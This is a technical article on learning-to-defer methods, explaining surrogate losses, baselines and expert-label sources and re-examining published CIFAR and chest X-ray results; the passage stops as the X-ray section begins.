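# Evaluating learning-to-defer methods with simulated and real human expert labels

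## Learning to defer and how its methods are scored

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier together with a rejector. The classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, and the rejector is a learned rule that determines whether the classifier or a human expert answers that case. The aim is for the classifier and the expert to make fewer mistakes together than either would alone. Researchers have proposed many training losses for this since 2018, and they rank the losses by experiment. In most of these experiments, they simulate the expert with a program or look up an answer that someone recorded earlier, instead of sending deferred cases to a person.

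*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) introduces learning to defer with the example of a hospital that wants to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. Under deferral, either a model or a radiologist makes the prediction for each image. The hospital could instead show the radiologist the model's prediction, but earlier studies had found that people rely too heavily on such advice when it is wrong.

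Each training example for such a system consists of the case $x$ (the image), the correct answer $y$, and the expert label $m$, which is the expert's answer for that case. The labels $y$ and $m$ must stay separate even when both come from people. In the X-ray example, $y$ could be the consensus of three or more radiologists and $m$ the reading of a single radiologist who had no part in that consensus. The radiologist may also have information that the model never receives, so $m$ can be right even when no model could determine the answer from the image.

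### The system loss and the ideal rule

Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $r(x)$ for the rejector's output, with 1 meaning "defer" and 0 meaning "let the classifier answer". The loss that everyone in the field wants to minimise is the team's error rate:

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A case therefore has a loss of 1 if the model or expert that answered it was wrong. One can add a fixed penalty for the expert's time, though most published comparisons set it to zero.

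Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out which classifier and rejector make this loss as small as possible. Let $\eta_i(x)$ be the probability that class $i$ is the correct answer given the image, and $e(x)$ the probability that the expert is right on it. The ideal classifier picks the class with the largest $\eta_i(x)$, exactly as it would with no expert around. The ideal rejector defers when

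$$e(x)\;\geq\;\max_i \eta_i(x),$$

that is, when the expert's chance of being right is at least that of the classifier's best guess. Suppose the best guess on an X-ray is pneumonia with probability 0.8. A radiologist who is right on 75% of images like it should not get the case, and one who is right on 90% should. If the classifier is at 0.55 and the radiologist at 0.52, the classifier keeps the image, unsure as it is.

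The rule depends on the expert only through $e(x)$, so it doesn't matter which wrong answer the expert would give or how accurate the expert is on average. An experimenter can therefore easily simulate an expert by specifying only where the expert is right and how often.

### Three surrogate losses

Gradient descent cannot minimise the system loss directly, because a small change to a network's weights usually changes none of the system's answers and so leaves the loss the same. Other algorithms do not solve this problem in general. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that even when some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not. Researchers therefore use surrogate losses,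 which are smooth functions that stand in for the error rate.

All three main surrogates use a network with one output score per class, $g_1,\dots,g_K$, and one extra score for deferring, $g_\perp$. The system defers when $g_\perp$ is at least as large as every class score. For two of the surrogates, a softmax turns the $K+1$ scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and $p_\perp$ that sum to one.

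The cross-entropy surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag is

$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp .$$

This loss is lower when the model puts more probability on the correct class and, if the expert was right, on deferring. For a fixed $x$, its expected value is $-\sum_i \eta_i\log p_i - e\log p_\perp$, which is minimized at $p_i=\eta_i/(1+e)$ and $p_\perp=e/(1+e)$. Because the denominators are the same, $p_\perp$ is the largest output exactly when $e$ is at least as large as every $\eta_i$, which is the ideal rule.

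Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, pointed to a weakness in this construction. To read off the expert's chance of being right one has to compute $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, and nothing stops a trained network from putting $p_\perp$ above one half, which makes the "probability" larger than 1. Their remedy was to drop the softmax and treat each score as a separate yes-or-no question. With $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, the one-vs-all surrogate is

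$$L_{OvA}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{i\neq y}\phi(-g_i)+\phi(-g_\perp)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\big(\phi(g_\perp)-\phi(-g_\perp)\big).$$

The last two terms amount to $\phi(g_\perp)$ when the expert is right and $\phi(-g_\perp)$ when the expert is wrong, so $g_\perp$ is trained only to predict whether the expert is right. The logistic function of $g_\perp$ then estimates $e(x)$ and always lies between 0 and 1. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) later traced the fault to $L_{CE}$ treating the class scores and the deferral score symmetrically, and introduced a softmax loss without that symmetry.

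The realizable surrogate, which Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from a different question: how likely is the team to be right? If the network's outputs were the odds of a lottery, the team would be right with probability $p_y$ through the classifier, plus $p_\perp$ through the expert if the expert is right on this case. The loss is twice the negative logarithm of that sum:

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp\big).$$

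Suppose the network puts 0.5 on the true class of an X-ray and 0.3 on deferring. If the radiologist is right, $L_{CE}=-\log 0.5-\log 0.3=0.69+1.20=1.90$ and $L_{RS}=-2\log 0.8=0.45$, using natural logarithms. If the radiologist is wrong, the deferral term drops out, so $L_{CE}=0.69$ and $L_{RS}=-2\log 0.5=1.39$. The table also includes a network that favors deferring, with 0.1 on the true class and 0.7 on deferring.

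| True class | Deferring | Expert | $L_{CE}$ | $L_{RS}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | right | 1.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | right | 2.66 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | wrong | 2.30 | 4.61 |

When the radiologist is right, both networks get the case right, one by answering and the other by deferring. $L_{RS}$ is 0.45 for both. $L_{CE}$ is 1.90 for the network that answers and 2.66 for the one that defers, because it penalizes low probability on the true class even when the network defers. The minimum of $L_{CE}$ on such a case is 1.39, reached when the network puts probability 0.5 on the true class and 0.5 on deferring. Unlike $L_{CE}$, $L_{RS}$ therefore lets a network give up on classifying cases that the expert gets right.

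(The one-vs-all loss needs separate yes-or-no probabilities. If those were 0.5 for the true class, 0.2 for the only other class and 0.3 for the expert being right, it would come to 2.12 with a correct radiologist and 1.27 with a mistaken one.)

### Why the losses need experiments to separate them

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, also minimises the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that $L_{CE}$ is consistent, and Verma and Nalisnick showed the same for the one-vs-all loss in 2022. Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that $L_{RS}$ is consistent in 2023, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. Many other consistent losses exist, because almost any sound loss for ordinary classification becomes a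 consistent deferral loss if one adds a term for the expert as in $L_{CE}$.

Consistency is therefore no basis for ranking these losses. With unlimited data and an unlimited model, minimising any of them gives the same rule, so any difference between them must come from finite data, a limited network or imperfect optimisation.

A stricter property separates some of these losses. A loss is realizable-consistent if, whenever the model class contains a classifier and rejector with zero error, minimising the loss finds a zero-error pair. $L_{RS}$ has this property for model classes that can be rescaled freely, such as linear models and common neural networks, but $L_{CE}$ and the one-vs-all loss lack it. Mozannar and colleagues use a small example to prove that $L_{CE}$ lacks it. The data fall into four groups of 37.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 25%, whose correct classes are A, B, A and C. The expert is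 right only on group 1. For each class, and for deferring, the model can choose a single group in which that output gets a positive score, and the score is zero in the other groups.

A perfect solution defers on group 1 and uses the detectors for B, A and C on groups 2, 3 and 4, but its $L_{CE}$ cannot go below about 1.22. If the model instead uses its only A-detector on group 1, which the expert already handles, $L_{CE}$ falls towards 0.69 as the scores grow. Group 3 then has no detector, so the classifier guesses among three classes there, and the team gets about 8% of all cases wrong. $L_{RS}$ orders the two solutions correctly because it goes to zero for the perfect one and stays above 0.34 for the other.

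How much this matters in practice depends on the model and the expert. A network large enough to learn A in both groups would remove this choice, and with it the advantage of $L_{RS}$. The construction also needs an expert whose skill ends abruptly at the edge of a group.

A consistent loss can also do badly on finite data when each deferral carries a charge. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, added a fixed charge $c_0$ for each deferral and examined the ideal network output under $L_{CE}$, extended to include the charge. On a case that the expert gets wrong, the ideal output for class $i$ becomes $(\eta_i+c_0)/(1+Kc_0)$. With 100 classes, a charge of 0.5 and no uncertainty about the right answer, that puts 2.9% on the correct class and 1.0% on each of the others. The correct class still has the highest output, so the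 loss is still consistent, but a network trained on a finite sample can easily confuse classes whose ideal outputs are so close. In their CIFAR-100 experiment (small photographs in 100 classes), the classifier's accuracy fell as the charge rose, even on its own training data.

### The baselines

Papers compare the surrogates with four older or simpler methods. One is selective prediction, which trains an ordinary classifier on all the data and defers to the expert whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold is the value that gives the highest system accuracy on a validation set. The expert's performance affects only this choice, so the method does not account for which inputs the expert handles well.

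Confidence comparison, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a separate model that predicts whether the expert will be right. The classifier or the expert then answers, whichever is estimated to be more likely right. This is the ideal rule with estimates in place of the true probabilities, and Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that it is consistent. They object that the classifier never adapts to the expert. In their example, a linear classifier faces two groups of patients, and the expert is always right on the majority group, whose classes no line can separate. A classifier trained on everyone compromises between the groups and fails on both, while one trained jointly with the rejector can concentrate on the minority. Here again, joint training helps only if the model is weak or there is too little data to train two models well.

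Madras and colleagues introduced the mixture-of-experts loss in 2018. In the multiclass version, the rejector has its own pair of scores, and the loss is the classifier's cross-entropy times the probability of keeping the case, plus the expert's 0-or-1 error times the probability of deferring. The two terms are on different scales. During training, the classifier's cross-entropy on the training set shrinks towards zero while the expert's error rate stays the same, so the loss increasingly favors keeping every case. Mozannar and Sontag observed this on the CIFAR-10 image set in 2020, where the system learned never to defer. The loss is realizable-consistent but not consistent, which is some evidence that neither kind of guarantee predicts much about a particular experiment.

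Differentiable triage (Okati and colleagues, 2021) works in two stages. First, in each pass over the data, the classifier trains only on cases where its loss is lower than the expert's. Then a rejector learns to predict which of the two has the lower loss. The method needs the expert's probability for each possible answer, which a person's recorded answer does not provide. Mozannar and colleagues therefore used right-or-wrong comparisons instead in their 2023 benchmark, and they attribute the method's poor results there to running it outside its intended setting.

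Tuning also makes results harder to compare. Mozannar and Sontag introduced a weight $\alpha$ that multiplies the class term of $L_{CE}$ when the expert is right. Values below 1 put less emphasis on learning to classify those cases, but the loss is guaranteed to be consistent only at $\alpha = 1$. Verma and Nalisnick fixed $\alpha$ at 1 when they compared $L_{CE}$ with their own loss, while the 2023 benchmark tuned it on validation data. The benchmark also includes a tuned version of $L_{RS}$, which blends it with ordinary cross-entropy. Two papers that both report a result for "$L_{CE}$" may therefore have trained with different losses.

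### System accuracy, coverage and the operating point

System accuracy is the share of all cases that the team answers correctly, and coverage is the share that the classifier answers itself. The two are tied together:

$$\text{system accuracy}=\text{coverage}\times\text{classifier accuracy on kept cases}+(1-\text{coverage})\times\text{expert accuracy on deferred cases}.$$

Suppose the classifier keeps 700 of 1,000 X-rays and gets 665 right, and the radiologist gets 270 of the other 300 right. Coverage is 70% and system accuracy is 93.5%. The radiologist's accuracy counts only on the 300 deferred images, which are not a random sample of the 1,000.

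By default, a trained system defers when $g_\perp$ is at least as high as the best class score. The threshold can be changed to require a larger or smaller margin, and each choice gives a different coverage. The operating point is the threshold at which the system would be used in practice. Some papers report accuracy at that point, and others plot accuracy against coverage across a range of thresholds.

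Cao and colleagues (2023) show how much a result can depend on whether systems are compared at their own operating points or under a cap on deferral. They simulated an expert on CIFAR-100 who is right 94% of the time on 40 of the 100 classes and guesses on the rest. At their own operating points, the $L_{CE}$ system and the system trained with their new loss had about the same accuracy, 78.1% and 77.8%, but the $L_{CE}$ system deferred 42% of the images and the other deferred 8%. When they capped deferral at 10%, the $L_{CE}$ system fell to 53.3% because its classifier had to answer many images it would have deferred. The other system was already under the cap, so its accuracy did not change. For a hospital with one radiologist on duty, the limit on deferrals would matter most, and comparing accuracy only at the operating points would hide its effect.

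### Where the expert label comes from

Everything so far treats $m$ as given. In published experiments it comes from one of four sources.

The cheapest way to get expert labels is to simulate them. The researcher writes a rule for when the expert is right, most commonly one that makes the expert accurate on some classes and has it guess on the others. A second model can also serve as the expert. For skin lesions, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) used a neural network with 74% accuracy and gave it patient metadata that the classifier did not get, to imitate a doctor with extra information. Simulation provides unlimited labels and lets the researcher set how sharply the expert's skill varies. This control is also a problem, because a jointly trained system can exploit sharp variation.

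When a dataset has several people's answers for each item, the expert can be a sampled annotator, meaning that one of those answers is drawn at random. The mistakes are then human mistakes, but the "expert" is a different person from case to case, with no stable strengths to learn beyond those the whole pool shares. If the correct answer is a consensus label from the same people, the expert's measured accuracy is also inflated, because the drawn answer was one of the votes. With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, a drawn annotator agrees with the majority 75% of the time even if all three toss coins. The expert then looks better than any classifier that has to predict the majority from the image alone.

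Recording the expert's labels separately avoids the shared vote, because those labels play no part in setting the correct answer. The 2023 benchmark has several datasets of this kind and several with sampled annotators. Separate labels can still come from many people. The crowd labels for CIFAR-10 are separate from the official classes, but each image has about fifty annotators, from whom the researchers draw. To learn one radiologist's habits, they would need that radiologist's answers on many cases.

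The remaining source is a live person who answers a case because the rejector has just sent it. This is the only source in which deferring can change the answer. A radiologist who knows that the software passes on only the hard images may read them more slowly, or trust an unremarkable one less. Labels recorded during routine work, before there was any rejector, cannot capture these effects. The mathematical formulation also excludes them, because Mozannar and colleagues define the human as a fixed predictor that returns the same answer to a case regardless of who asks or what came before it.

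## CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who knows the first k classes

In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag tested their cross-entropy surrogate on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert defined by a short rule in the code, and later papers still use versions of that rule. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs, each showing an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The expert is class-limited, meaning that it is accurate on chosen classes and guesses on the rest. It always labels images from the first $k$ classes correctly, where $k$ is a number from 1 to 10. On any other image it picks one of the ten class names at random, so it is right one time in ten. With $k=5$, for example, the expert always recognises cats and deer but guesses on dogs and ships.

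The classifier was a 28-layer WideResNet, an image-recognition network. With careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), this type of network gets 96.2% of the test images right. Mozannar and Sontag used a smaller version without augmentation, which lowered accuracy to 90.47%, because they wanted to compare training methods on a fixed model rather than get a high score. Each system trained for 200 passes over the 50,000 training images, by which point the network fit them perfectly. The deferral system was the same network with an eleventh output for deferring.

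### What the design allows at k = 5

Some arithmetic shows how much a deferral system could gain here before any loss comes into it. The expert alone gets every image from the five known classes right and a tenth of the others, which makes 55%. The classifier alone gets 90.47%. A rejector that sends exactly the known classes to the expert and keeps the rest would give

$$0.5\times 100\%+0.5\times 90.47\%=95.2\%.$$

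If the classifier is right with probability $a$ on every class, perfect routing adds $\frac{k}{10}(1-a)$ to its accuracy. At $k=5$ that is 4.8 points for the weakened network and 1.9 points for one with 96.2% accuracy, so weakening the network made the available gain two and a half times as large.

Joint training could in principle exceed the 95.2%, because a classifier that only receives images from five classes can rule out the other five and will then confuse fewer images than a ten-way classifier.

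The rejector's job is also unusually easy. Let $s(x)$ be the probability, given the image, that it belongs to one of the known classes. The expert's chance of being right is then

$$e(x)=s(x)+0.1\,(1-s(x))=0.1+0.9\,s(x).$$

An image might show a cat, which the expert knows, or a dog, which the expert doesn't. If the probabilities are 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, the expert's probability of being correct, $e(x)$, is 0.505, so the classifier should answer "dog". At 0.48 and 0.52, $e(x)$ is 0.532, so the ideal rejector defers. It also defers whenever the classifier's best guess is a class the expert knows, however sure the classifier is.

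Finding the expert's region therefore only requires recognising the class, which the classifier has to do anyway. The only other thing to learn about the expert is its accuracy on each of the ten classes, and with 5,000 training images per class, simple averages would estimate these almost exactly. This does not apply to a person whose accuracy depends on something other than the class.

### The 2020 results on CIFAR-10

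Mozannar and Sontag compared their loss with confidence comparison, the mixture-of-experts loss, and a baseline they call a learned oracle. For the learned oracle, they trained a rejector to recognise images from the first $k$ classes and deferred every image it placed in them. The table gives system accuracy in percent for five values of $k$. The accuracies for the expert alone and for perfect routing follow from the formulas above, and the others are measured.

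| $k$ | Expert alone | Perfect routing | $L_{CE}$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $L_{CE}$, $\alpha=1$ | Confidence comparison | Learned oracle | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 91.4 | 90.92 | 90.41 | 90.47 | 89.54 | 90.40 |
| 3 | 37 | 93.3 | 91.94 | 91.47 | 90.71 | 89.48 | 90.40 |
| 5 | 55 | 95.2 | 93.66 | 93.40 | 92.52 | 90.64 | 90.40 |
| 7 | 73 | 97.1 | 97.11 | 96.49 | 95.50 | 95.28 | 90.40 |
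| 9 | 91 | 99.0 | 99.00 | 97.70 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 95.09 |

The paper's main result is that $L_{CE}$ beats confidence comparison by 1.01 points on average and the learned oracle by 1.94. These averages are over all values of $k$, and the lead at a single $k$ can be quite different. They appear to come from the version with $\alpha=0.5$, whose lead for $k$ from 1 to 9 averages 1.94 points over the learned oracle and 1.10 over confidence comparison. Including $k=10$, where every method scores 100%, lowers the average lead over confidence comparison to 0.99.

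With the consistent setting, $\alpha=1$, the average lead over confidence comparison is about 0.5 points. The lead is 0.88 at $k=5$, but confidence comparison is slightly ahead at $k=1$, 8 and 9. Mozannar and Sontag explain that the inconsistent version does better because it defers whenever the expert is likely to be right, which helps when the expert is perfect on some classes and random on the others. So half of the headline margin comes from a setting that suits this simulation. The accuracies also have no error bars. With 10,000 test images, a single accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about 0.25 points from chance alone.

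The learned oracle's rejector was trained to predict exactly where the expert is right, yet at $k=1$, 2 and 3 the team did worse than the classifier alone. The rejector makes mistakes, and it defers an image to the expert even when the classifier is certain and the rejector is not. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that with limited data and a limited network, knowing where the expert is right is not enough, and the rejector must also use the classifier's confidence.

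At $k=5$, $L_{CE}$ (with $\alpha=1$) beat confidence comparison because its classifier was more accurate on the images it kept, at 95.4% against 92.5%. The two systems had almost the same coverage, 71% and 72%. On the deferred images, the expert was right 88.8% of the time under $L_{CE}$ and 92.8% under confidence comparison. Since the expert scores 100% on the classes it knows and 10% on the others, about 12% of the images that $L_{CE}$ deferred must have come from classes the expert doesn't know, compared with 8% for confidence comparison. $L_{CE}$ was therefore worse at finding the expert's classes, but it made up for this by deferring images that its classifier would probably have got wrong, including some on which the expert could only guess.

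Both systems also left far more images to the classifier than the 50% that perfect routing would. When the classifier is already confident that an image shows an airplane, deferring gains almost nothing.

The margin was largest when training data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and $k=5$, $L_{CE}$ reached 70.12% and confidence comparison 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap to confidence comparison having to train two networks, while their method trains one. The coverage figures suggest another cause. At 2,000 images, the $L_{CE}$ system kept 36% of cases and got 71.5% of them right, while confidence comparison kept 73% and got 59% right. With more data, the coverage of $L_{CE}$ rose to 71%, but that of confidence comparison stayed between 66% and 75% throughout. A network that has memorised a small training set tends to be overconfident on new images, which would explain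 why the baseline kept so many cases it should have passed to the expert. If so, some of the 8-point gap comes from a badly placed threshold, and adjusting the threshold on validation data might have closed that part without a new loss.

The mixture-of-experts system scored 90.40% for every $k$ up to 7, because it almost never deferred once the classifier's training loss was close to zero. In this implementation the classifier trained on its own cross-entropy, and the rejector weighed the classifier's loss against the expert's, which was 0 for a right answer and $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ for a wrong one. The better scores at $k=8$ and $k=9$ (94.48% and 95.09%) come from about halfway through training. By the end the rejector had stopped deferring there too, although at $k=9$ the expert alone gets 91%, which is better than a system that never defers.

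### The CIFAR-100 variant

Mozannar and Sontag repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100. The expert knew the first k classes, with k going from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. It was right on those classes 94% of the time, to imitate the best published classifiers at the time, and guessed among all 100 classes on the rest. This time they trained the WideResNet with augmentation, and it reached 79.28% accuracy without the expert.

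If the expert is right with probability $q$ on known classes and the classifier's accuracy is $a$, perfect routing adds the share of known classes times $(q-a)$. On CIFAR-100 with $k=50$, that is $0.5\times(94-79.28)=7.4$ points, more than on CIFAR-10 because the task is harder. $L_{CE}$ gained 4.5 of those points, reaching 83.8%, and confidence comparison gained 2.6, reaching 81.9%.

The reported average lead of $L_{CE}$ over confidence comparison is 1.60 points for $k$ between 30 and 90. That range leaves out the three settings where the two methods were about level. The lead was below 0.2 points at $k=10$ and $k=20$, and confidence comparison was ahead by 0.15 at $k=100$. Over all ten settings, the average lead is about 1.2 points. $L_{CE}$ also deferred more images at every $k$, with 25% against 13% for confidence comparison at $k=50$. The experiment does not penalize deferral, so the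 comparison does not account for the expert's extra work.

### The 2023 rerun with a three-layer network

Mozannar and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 design again in 2023, as the semi-synthetic part of a larger benchmark. They kept the expert's rule and replaced the WideResNet with a simple convolutional network of three layers. They divided the 60,000 images at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, repeated each run five times with different splits, and kept the training epoch with the best validation accuracy. At $k=5$ the system accuracies were:

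| Method | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| Realizable surrogate $L_{RS}$ (tuned) | 0.795 |
| One-vs-all surrogate | 0.786 |
| $L_{CE}$ (tuned $\alpha$) | 0.785 |
| Differentiable triage | 0.749 |
| Selective prediction | 0.747 |
| Confidence comparison | 0.621 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.550 |

Across all values of $k$, $L_{RS}$ led the second-best method by 0.8 points on average and by 2.8 at most. The three surrogates are within one point of each other at $k=5$, but the gap between $L_{CE}$ and confidence comparison is 16.4 points. That gap was about 1 point in 2020.

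The mixture-of-experts score of 0.550 is exactly what the expert gets alone ($0.5\times1+0.5\times0.1$). This system therefore probably deferred every image, whereas in 2020 it never deferred. The accuracy is the only evidence for this, but there is a plausible mechanism. An untrained ten-class classifier has a cross-entropy of about 2.30, while a wrong answer from the expert adds a loss of only 1 when the expert's error is scored as 0 or 1. Deferring therefore gives a lower loss on every image at the start of training. Because the classifier's loss is multiplied by the probability of keeping the case, a system that defers nearly everything also stops training its classifier. In 2020 a wrong answer from the expert added a loss of 2.30 and the classifier learned independently of the rejector, so the system could instead move toward never deferring. If this explanation is right, a small change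 in the loss for expert errors moves the baseline from never deferring to always deferring.

Confidence comparison also seems to have failed. Selective prediction started from a classifier trained in the same way, and its threshold could always be set so low that it deferred nothing, so the classifier alone was probably at or a little below 0.747. Confidence comparison used the same kind of classifier and a second network to predict the expert's correctness, yet it scored more than 12 points below selective prediction. A sound estimate of when to defer should not lower accuracy that much, so one of the two networks must have been badly miscalibrated. Mozannar and colleagues also tuned a threshold on validation data for selective prediction and $L_{RS}$, but for confidence comparison they compared the two raw confidences directly.

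### How much of the margin comes from the network

Part of the jump from 1 point to 16 surely comes from the smaller network. With a classifier at 74.7%, perfect routing at $k=5$ would give 87.4%, a gain of almost 13 points, compared with 4.8 in 2020. The larger possible gain leaves more room for methods to differ.

But the two experiments also differ in the optimiser, the number of epochs, the amount of training data, the tuning of $\alpha$ and the rule for choosing the final model. Neither paper changes only the network on CIFAR-10. The closest to a controlled test is the 2020 experiment on training-set size, which kept the network, the expert and the loss the same. The lead over confidence comparison shrank from about 8 points with 2,000 images to about 1 with 50,000. Training on little data weakens a classifier in much the same way as using a small network, so this result supports the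 view that the lead is larger when the classifier is weaker.

A toy experiment in the 2020 paper also supports this. Mozannar and Sontag drew two groups of points from random Gaussian distributions in ten dimensions, gave the expert the best possible linear rule for one group, and allowed only linear classifiers and rejectors. A linear classifier cannot fit both groups well. Over 200 trials, $L_{CE}$ with $\alpha=0$, which does not train the classifier on cases the expert gets right, beat confidence comparison by 6.4 points on average. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1, it only matched confidence comparison. The gain was large when the model was too weak to fit all the data and the loss let it ignore the cases the expert got right.

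In practice, the strength of the classifier therefore matters at least as much as the choice of loss. A hospital that fine-tunes a large pretrained model has a classifier closer to the 96.2% network than to the 75% one, so it should expect the smaller margins.

### How later papers reuse the design

Cao and colleagues (2023) adapted the class-limited expert to CIFAR-100, using an expert who knew the first 20, 40 or 60 classes. They set accuracy on those classes to either 94%, as in the 2020 work, or 75%, as in Verma and Nalisnick. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) simulates ten experts instead of one. Each is perfect on $H$ of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and always wrong on the others, and their sets of known classes partly overlap. The system has to adapt to an expert it has not seen before from a short record of that expert's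 past answers. Margins in the table are in percentage points of system accuracy.

| Source | Year | Expert's rule | Base network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | 2020 | CIFAR-10: perfect on 5 classes, guesses on the rest | 28-layer WideResNet, 90.47% alone | $L_{CE}$ over confidence comparison: 0.9 ($\alpha=1$) or 1.1 ($\alpha=0.5$) |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 2020 | CIFAR-100: 94% on 50 classes, guesses on the rest | 28-layer WideResNet, 79.28% alone | $L_{CE}$ over confidence comparison: 1.9 |
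| Mozannar and colleagues | 2023 | CIFAR-10: perfect on 5 classes, guesses on the rest | Three-layer network | $L_{RS}$ over $L_{CE}$: 1.0 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2023 | CIFAR-100: 94% on 20, 40 or 60 classes, guesses on the rest | 28-layer WideResNet | New softmax loss over $L_{CE}$: 0.0, −0.3, −0.6 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2023 | The same with 75% | 28-layer WideResNet | New softmax loss over $L_{CE}$: 0.9, 0.8, 1.6 |
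| Ramgolam and colleagues | 2025 | CIFAR-10: ten experts, each perfect on 8 classes and always wrong on 2 | Two-block network, 76.3% alone | Adaptive system over classifier alone: 12.7; over one system trained on all experts pooled: 3.4 |

Cao and colleagues' new loss performs about as well as $L_{CE}$ when the expert is 94% accurate, but better when the expert is 75% accurate. A 75% expert is about as good as the classifier on the known classes, so routing by class gains almost nothing, and the rejector has to pick out individual images on which the classifier is unsure. $L_{CE}$ leads to too much deferral here. With 60 known classes, the model trained with it sent 40% of the images to the expert and had an overall error of 24.1%, while the model trained with the new loss sent 7% and had an error of 22.5%.

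The two WideResNet studies on CIFAR-100 both trained $L_{CE}$ on a 28-layer network with a 94% expert, so comparing them gives a check on reproducibility. For 20, 40 and 60 known classes, Mozannar and Sontag reported system accuracies of 79.4%, 82.1% and 85.2%, while Cao and colleagues got 75.4%, 78.1% and 81.3%. The results differ by about 4 points despite using the same loss and expert rule. This is more than the lead of $L_{CE}$ over confidence comparison at any $k$ in Mozannar and Sontag's study, and more than the gap in system accuracy between $L_{CE}$ and the new softmax loss in any setting of Cao and colleagues' study. The network's width or the training recipe may explain the difference. Leads of 1 point in different papers therefore can't be compared with each other.

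Ramgolam and colleagues use a small network because, they write, CIFAR-10 is largely solved, so a strong network would be nearly perfect and make deferral trivial. They also choose the expert's strength deliberately, since a weak expert is rarely worth asking and a nearly perfect one makes the classifier redundant, and they recommend $H=8$. With weaker experts, the adaptive systems gained between 4 and 5 points over the classifier alone at $H=5$, but every system did worse than the classifier alone at $H=2$, by between 0.9 and 12.3 points. Perfect routing would have gained 4.7 points at $H=2$.

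The 12.7-point gain at $H=8$ also depends on the baseline, which is the classifier alone at 76.3% accuracy. The simulated experts alone were right about 82% of the time, so the gain over them is about 7 points.

### The case for and against the class-limited expert

The main advantage of this design is that the correct deferral decisions are known, because the experimenter wrote the expert's rule. Anyone can compute the accuracy of perfect routing and see whether a system fell short in classifying or in deferring, as in the breakdown at $k=5$. With real experts, $e(x)$ has to be estimated, so a shortfall could come from classifying, deferring, or the estimate itself. The experimenter can also vary $k$ to see where a method stops helping, which is how the losses at $H=2$ were found. Mozannar and Sontag note that collecting expert labels for a whole dataset can be prohibitively expensive, while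 the simulated expert labels all 50,000 training images at once for free. The design works very well for catching gross failures, such as a system that never defers.

The main objection to this simulation is that the expert's mistakes depend only on the image's class, not on its difficulty. The simulated expert labels even the blurriest cat correctly but guesses on even the sharpest ship. People tend to fail on unclear images, which networks often get wrong too. This overlap limits the gain because a rejector can recover the classifier's mistakes only on images that the expert gets right. At $k=5$, the 4.8 points of built-in gain are exactly the classifier's errors on the five known classes, all of which the simulated expert corrects. If a real expert also missed half of those images, a rejector could recover at most 2.4 points there, whatever loss it was trained with. Simulations in which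 the expert's errors depend on several features of the case partly address this objection.

The drop from 100% to 10% is also far steeper than any seen in people labelling the same photographs. Crowd workers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 90.5% on their worst class to 97.9% on their best. The simulated expert's guesses are also inconsistent with what it knows. At $k=5$, someone who recognises every airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer would know that a picture of a horse shows none of these and would guess among the other five classes, for an accuracy of 20% instead of 10%. At $k=9$, such a person would get the tenth class right by elimination.

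Steep drops in the expert's accuracy between classes favour methods that give up on whole classes, as $L_{CE}$ with $\alpha=0.5$ in effect does, and a method developed on this expert may come to depend on those drops. Ramgolam and colleagues report such a dependence in their own system, which learns an expert's habits from as few as 20 labels. They warn that it needs an expert who is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image, because a few inconsistent answers among those labels can disproportionately hurt its performance.

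## Chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, scored at every level of coverage

In the CIFAR experiments, the simulated expert's skill depended on the correct answer. In the chest X-ray experiment from the same 2020 paper, Mozannar and Sontag made it depend on whether the patient has a medical device. For each method, they also plotted the team's performance at every level of coverage, rather than reporting a single accuracy.

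The images come from CheXpert, a public collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program labelled them for 14 observations, using the radiology reports. Mozannar and Sontag used five of these: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each is a separate yes-or-no task with its own deferral decisions.

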